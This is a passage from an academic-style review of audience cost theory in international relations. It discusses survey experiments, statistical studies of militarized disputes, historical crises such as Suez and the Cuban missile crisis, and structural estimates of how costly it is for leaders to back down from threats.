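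Ashworth and Ramsay assume that citizens stick to their policy. All leaders in the model are equally able, so once a crisis is over, citizens neither gain nor lose by dismissing the leader. Earlier models by Alastair Smith (1998) and Slantchev (2006) give citizens a motive by letting leaders differ in quality, so that voters can learn something about whether to keep a leader from his conduct in a crisis. Slantchev models politicians and the media, and Ashworth and Ramsay cite his work among those on the problems that arise for audience costs when leaders can manipulate what the public learns. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, likewise argue that audience costs depend on how leaders reach the public.

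Voters need not be thinking about the future when they punish a leader for backing down. In Acharya and Grillo's *A Behavioral Foundation for Audience Costs*, voters compare what they get with what they had come to expect. A public challenge can raise their expectations, so a retreat feels like a loss even if the country is no worse off than before.

### Do leaders and their adversaries expect the punishment?

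A penalty can discourage leaders from bluffing only if they expect it. In 2006 Tomz and three students interviewed 75 members of the British House of Commons and gave 47 of them a version of the invasion story with a British prime minister. Of the 27 who read about an empty threat, 59 percent thought that most British voters would disapprove, compared with 15 percent of the 20 who read that the prime minister stayed out. The groups are small, and the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 19 to 66 points, but even 19 points is a substantial difference.

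The interviewers also asked who was more likely to lose power after backing down, the leader of a democracy or a dictator. Forty-six percent chose the democratic leader, 32 percent chose the dictator, and 22 percent saw no difference. Members who chose the dictator said he has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong. Several added that losing power is worse for a dictator, who may be killed, than for a prime minister, who can retire.

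A threat works as a signal only if the country that receives it also expects citizens to punish a leader who backs down. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this by reversing the perspective in Tomz's design. In October 2025 they ran a preregistered survey of 1,404 people in the United States. Respondents read about a Country A that objects to an American military base in a neighbouring country. In half the stories, Country A's leader threatens to remove the base by force if the United States does not withdraw. The United States says it will stay, and Country A does nothing. Takei and colleagues also varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship.

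Respondents then said whether they thought the people of Country A approved of how their leader had handled the situation. The share who thought so was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The drop was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Before learning how the story ended, respondents also judged how likely Country A was to attack if the base stayed. The threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. This is evidence that the public does not see democracies' threats as much more credible than dictatorships'. But the reported significance levels imply margins of error of about 10 points on both comparisons between regimes, so the data are still compatible with a democratic advantage of 7 or 8 points.

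Approval is also an imperfect measure of the audience cost in Fearon's model. A dictator and a prime minister who each lose 30 points of approval don't run the same risk of losing office, and Takei and colleagues didn't ask respondents about that risk. Their respondents were ordinary citizens, whereas in a real crisis officials have to interpret foreign threats. The researchers chose a public sample partly because experiments on elites are usually too small to detect modest effects, and they cite earlier work on resolve in which members of the Israeli parliament answered much as the American public did.

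People may believe a threat for reasons other than audience costs. Comparing public threats with private ones, which the leader's own citizens never hear about, helps isolate the effect of those costs. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024) made this comparison with 1,203 US citizens, who judged how likely countries with randomly varied features were to stand firm in a crisis. Both kinds of threat made a country seem more likely to stand firm, but public threats were only slightly more effective. Their advantage varied with domestic conditions, which supports the idea that audience costs cause it. But if private threats work nearly as well, audience costs explain only a small part of why these respondents believed a threat. People may take private threats seriously because a leader caught bluffing still loses credibility with the adversary.

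## Are threats by democracies more credible?

Fearon's model implies that the state whose audience costs grow faster is less likely to back down, but it does not distinguish democracies from other states. A claim about democracies therefore needs the further assumption that elected leaders face stronger audiences than other leaders do. Fearon made that assumption because elections give citizens an easy way to punish a leader, but he called it only a "plausible working hypothesis".

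Later authors disagree about how much of the theory rests on the assumption that democratic leaders face higher audience costs. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, holds that the theory implies nothing about types of government, so evidence against a democratic advantage is not evidence against the theory. Snyder and Borghard count the advantage among Fearon's own predictions: democracies should win more of their disputes and make fewer exploratory threats that they might have to abandon. Both readings are fair, since the mathematics doesn't depend on who the audience is, but Fearon did draw conclusions about democracies from it. If those conclusions are false, the error may lie only in the assumption about democratic leaders.

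### The early evidence

Nobody in the 1990s could measure audience costs directly, so researchers used democracy as a proxy. Joe Eyerman and Robert Hart found in 1996 that crises between two democracies went through fewer stages of escalation than other crises, as the model implies for two states with strong audiences. But the same pattern would appear if democracies thought it wrong to threaten each other. Partell and Palmer (1999) also used regime type as a proxy in a study of militarized disputes, and their results fitted Fearon's claim that a strong audience makes a state's opponent more likely to give way.

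In *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, Schultz (1999) looked for a prediction on which two accounts of democracy disagree. In the first, elections make war politically riskier for a leader, so a government threatened by a democracy has reason to doubt that the democracy will fight and should resist more often. In the second, democracies are better at revealing their intentions and bluff less, so their targets should resist less often. The number of wars can't distinguish between them, because both accounts are compatible with either more war or less.

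Schultz used 1,654 disputes from 1816 to 1980 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, and checked whether the target took any military action in return. He controlled for power, geography, alliances and the issue at stake. Targets were almost 25 percent less likely to respond militarily when the initiator was a democracy, a difference about as large as that between facing a major power and facing a minor one. The difference didn't depend on whether the target was also a democracy. The result was statistically significant only when he left out disputes during the world wars, when targets of all kinds responded less often. Democracies might also choose targets that are unlikely to respond, but Schultz tentatively ruled out this explanation with a partial test.

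Even so, audience costs may not be the reason. Schultz had proposed a different one the year before. An opposition party wants to win the next election, so if the public doesn't want a war, the party gains by saying so, and the foreign government hears it. If the opposition supports the threat, it gives up an easy line of attack, which suggests that the public supports the government. A prime minister could then make a convincing threat even if voters would readily forgive a retreat. Audience costs and open opposition both predict less resistance to democracies' threats, so Schultz's data don't show which explanation is right.

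An opposition's statements are more informative if it would sometimes support a government it hopes to replace. In *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, a longer working version of his 2012 article, Slantchev points out that an opposition in a democracy can say anything that might win votes, while one in an autocracy may be too frightened to criticise. He therefore thinks a free and unbiased press may matter more than the form of government.

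### Audiences without elections

In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks questioned whether dictators lack audiences. For a leader to face an audience cost that foreigners take seriously, some group at home must be able to act together against him, it must think worse of him for retreating from a threat than for never making one, and foreign governments must be able to see that he is vulnerable. None of these conditions requires voters. Soviet officials removed Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the cooperation of the KGB, which he didn't control, and nearly all of them kept their posts. Saddam Hussein's ministers were in a much worse position to remove him, because he used the intelligence services to find dissenters and had filled the top offices with relatives and loyalists who would probably have fallen with him.

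Weeks ran a test like Schultz's for 1946 to 1999, but separated autocracies by how they were run. She estimated that a target would respond militarily about 27 percent of the time to a stable democracy, and just as rarely to a single-party state or a monarchy governed by a whole family. The figure was 37 percent for military regimes and 48 percent for personalist dictators, who control the security services and appointments themselves. For new democracies it was 44 percent, perhaps because foreigners had not yet seen whether anyone would obey the new rules. By these estimates, the democratic advantage is mostly over personalist dictators and unstable governments.

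This is a problem for Schultz's explanation, which relies on opposition parties, because single-party states ban them. It is much less of a problem for Fearon's model, which needs an audience but not an election. But the estimates are imprecise. The margin of error for military regimes includes the democratic figure, so Weeks could not show that these regimes do worse than democracies. Even so, a real gap of several points would be easy to miss.

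### What counts as a threat?

Schultz and Weeks both relied on the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which includes any threat, display or use of force by one state against another and was not designed for studying threats. If a patrol boat seized a foreign trawler and the trawler's government merely protested, Schultz's test would count this as a challenge that the target did not resist, although nobody had issued a threat or conceded anything. In about 27 percent of his cases, the initiator was not demanding any change to the status quo, though he reports that leaving these out made no difference.

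Snyder and Borghard report that Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser reviewed the best-known statistical studies and found that cases without any relevant threat dominated the data. In 2012, Downes and Sechser repeated the comparison on a dataset of actual threats and found no advantage for democracies.

That is probably the most damaging statistical result for the democratic advantage, because it removes the evidence that made people believe in that advantage. It also weakens Weeks's findings, which come from the same kind of data as Schultz's. It does not quite prove that all threats are equally credible, because a government whose threats are more credible can demand more. If the same demands would succeed 60 percent of the time for a democracy and 40 percent of the time for a dictator, the democracy might raise its demands until it too succeeded only 40 percent of the time.

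### Suez and other crises

Snyder and Borghard's search for audience costs since 1945 covered crises in which democracies threatened autocracies, and concentrated on those that looked most favourable to the theory. They give four reasons for finding hardly any:

- Leaders avoid threats that commit them. They warn of "grave consequences" without saying what, when or where, and so can retreat without plainly breaking their word.
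- The public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier.
- People who worry about national honour do so whether or not the leader has made a threat.
- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end do not reason about the other side's audience in the way the theory requires.

The clearest ultimatum they found was at Suez. In July 1956 President Nasser of Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British and French company had been running. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, then demanded that both armies withdraw from the canal within twelve hours and that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to intervene with whatever force was necessary if these demands were not met. Nasser refused. Britain and France bombed his airfields and landed a small force at the northern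 end of the canal, but the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars, and on 6 November the British and French stopped and began to withdraw.

There is little sign that British voters punished the prime minister, Anthony Eden, for backing down, although Fearon's theory predicts that they would. In September, 49 percent of the British public opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 percent favoured it. On 1 and 2 November, 44 percent thought the military action wrong and 37 percent thought it right. After the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with Eden's handling of the situation. In December, 53 percent said he had been right to accept the ceasefire, while 34 percent wanted the operation to have continued. Eden resigned in January because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. Labour had attacked him for using force, not for stopping, and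 the Conservatives who objected to the withdrawal had been hawks before the ultimatum.

Nasser watched film of a huge anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square and cancelled his plans to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla. Snyder and Borghard see this as support for Schultz, because open dissent showed Nasser how divided Britain was. They also see it as evidence against Fearon, because Eden's accountability to the public made his threat less credible.

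The last point seems too strong. If the British public would not punish Eden for retreating, he faced little or no audience cost, and Fearon's model implies that his threat should not have convinced anyone. Suez is mainly evidence against the assumption that a democratic leader always has an audience that wants him to stand firm. It is also an imperfect example of an empty threat, since Britain and France did attack. Snyder and Borghard reply that a token use of force should expose a leader to more criticism, not less, and that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had carried out the threat.

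Snyder and Borghard did find some traces of the mechanism elsewhere. When President Kennedy learned in October 1962 that Soviet missiles were already in Cuba, he regretted having said publicly the month before that he would not accept them. But most Americans had wanted tougher action against Cuba even before that warning, and pressure from hawks was one reason he issued it. Snyder and Borghard conclude that audience costs appear, if at all, as a secondary complication when the public is already hawkish.

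Their ideal evidence would be a case in which the public opposed force, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished him for not following through. They found no such case. The standard is demanding because few leaders would publicly commit themselves to a war that most of their voters don't want.

### Would a working mechanism be visible?

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying about a dozen great-power crises. According to Slantchev, Trachtenberg argued that democratic leaders prefer not to create audience costs because they want to keep their freedom of action, that adversaries ignore any public commitments leaders do make, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

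Slantchev accepts the last of these for many crises, but thinks the other two conflict. Leaders would have no reason to avoid public commitments unless retreating from them was costly, and if it was, adversaries would have to be "consistently and persistently dense" not to notice. He also finds audience costs in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco, and his government suffered serious political damage when it accepted a settlement the public saw as humiliating. Because Imperial Germany was not a democracy, the case supports the existence of audience costs but weakens the claim that democracies have an advantage in generating them.

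The two claims may not conflict as much as Slantchev thinks. A leader can know that his public will punish him while a foreign government fails to understand this, since people tend to see an adversary as more united than it is. Before the missile crisis, the Soviet foreign minister told Khrushchev that missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in the United States, and Khrushchev went ahead. If such misunderstandings are common, audience costs could still push leaders into wars they would rather avoid, but would do little to warn the other side.

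In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu (2012) express their own doubts about audience costs but are not convinced by the case histories. They argue that process tracing, which reconstructs how a decision was made step by step, is much less effective at detecting audience costs than Trachtenberg and others believe. A leader who never considers a bluff because it would be politically disastrous is unlikely to write a memorandum about it. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders sometimes fail to carry out their threats, and that historians can then examine what happened.

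Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an audience cost. India's prime minister Nehru published his correspondence with China over their disputed border in 1959, to public outrage, and the two countries went to war in 1962. He reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up the territory. Slantchev considers this an example of the audience cost mechanism, since a dispute that might have been settled in private became intractable once it was public. Snyder and Borghard disagree. They think Indians were angry about Chinese encroachment, not about any gap between Nehru's words and his actions, and that Nehru was a hawk regardless of public pressure.

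Snyder and Borghard count only punishment for inconsistency as an audience cost. Slantchev would also count punishment for going against a public that the crisis itself has made more belligerent. His broader definition explains why the cost would grow as a crisis goes on, as Fearon's model requires, but it makes audience costs harder to distinguish from ordinary disagreement over policy.

### Estimating the cost from what states do

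Some researchers have tried to infer audience costs from governments' behaviour. They model disputes as a game in which each government does the best it can given what it expects of the other, then look for the audience costs that make the game's predictions best fit the recorded disputes. Leaders in the game foresee being punished for backing down, so leaders' caution also counts as evidence.

Kurizaki and Whang (2015) did this with disputes from 1919 to 1939. They assumed that a country's audience cost rises in a straight line with its democracy score, on a scale from −10 to 10, and estimated that audience costs exist only above a score of about −5. By that estimate, many governments well short of democracy would face audience costs too. But because their method assumes the link with democracy, it can't test whether democracy is a good measure of audience costs.

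*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, by Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco, drops that assumption and estimates a separate audience cost for each of 125 countries. Their monthly data cover 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. Each month, both countries in a pair choose between peace, a crisis-level action such as a threat, and a war-level action such as an attack. A country incurs its audience cost when it reduces its hostility during a dispute and its opponent does not.

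All 125 estimates implied that backing down is costly, although the method allowed for the opposite. Democracies had higher costs on average, but the rank correlation with the democracy score was only 0.18, so democracy is a poor proxy for audience costs. Turkmenistan and Belarus, both autocracies, had high costs. South Korea, Israel and India had moderate costs for democracies, perhaps because voters who live with a dangerous rival give their leaders more leeway. Autocracies averaged about 12 on the model's scale where the law provided for removing the chief executive and 8 where it did not. Personalist leaders had lower costs than democratic ones, as Weeks had predicted.

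These estimates measure whatever a country loses by backing down first, which could include its reputation abroad as well as punishment at home. In the estimates, this cost also stays the same however long a dispute lasts, so they do not test Fearon's war-of-attrition model.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then used the fitted game to calculate what would happen if one country's audience cost rose slightly. They did this for each country in every pair.

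| Effect of a higher audience cost for one country | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| It backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| It starts disputes more often | 81% |
| Its opponent starts disputes less often | 84% |
| The two countries are at peace more of the time | 65% |

Several earlier statistical studies had found that higher audience costs discourage a country from starting disputes. Here, higher audience costs usually encourage a country to start them, because it can expect its opponent to give way. Schultz had predicted this in 1999 from a simpler model.

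The opponent expects the country to stand firm and becomes more reluctant to start a dispute. Imagine two countries that each start a dispute in 4 months out of 100. Suppose that raising one country's audience cost adds 1 to its own number and subtracts 2 from the other's. If only one country's cost rises, it starts 5 disputes and its opponent starts 2. If both costs rise, each starts 3, because the other's higher cost deters it more than its own emboldens it. These numbers are invented, but the calculations by Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco show the same pattern. In 80 percent of pairs, raising both countries' costs by the same amount brings more peace in the long run.

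Higher audience costs do not always make peace more likely. In the case of Israel and Lebanon, peace becomes more likely if Israel's audience costs rise but less likely if Lebanon's do. With higher audience costs for Lebanon, both countries would start fewer disputes, but those disputes would last longer because Lebanon would be slower to back down.
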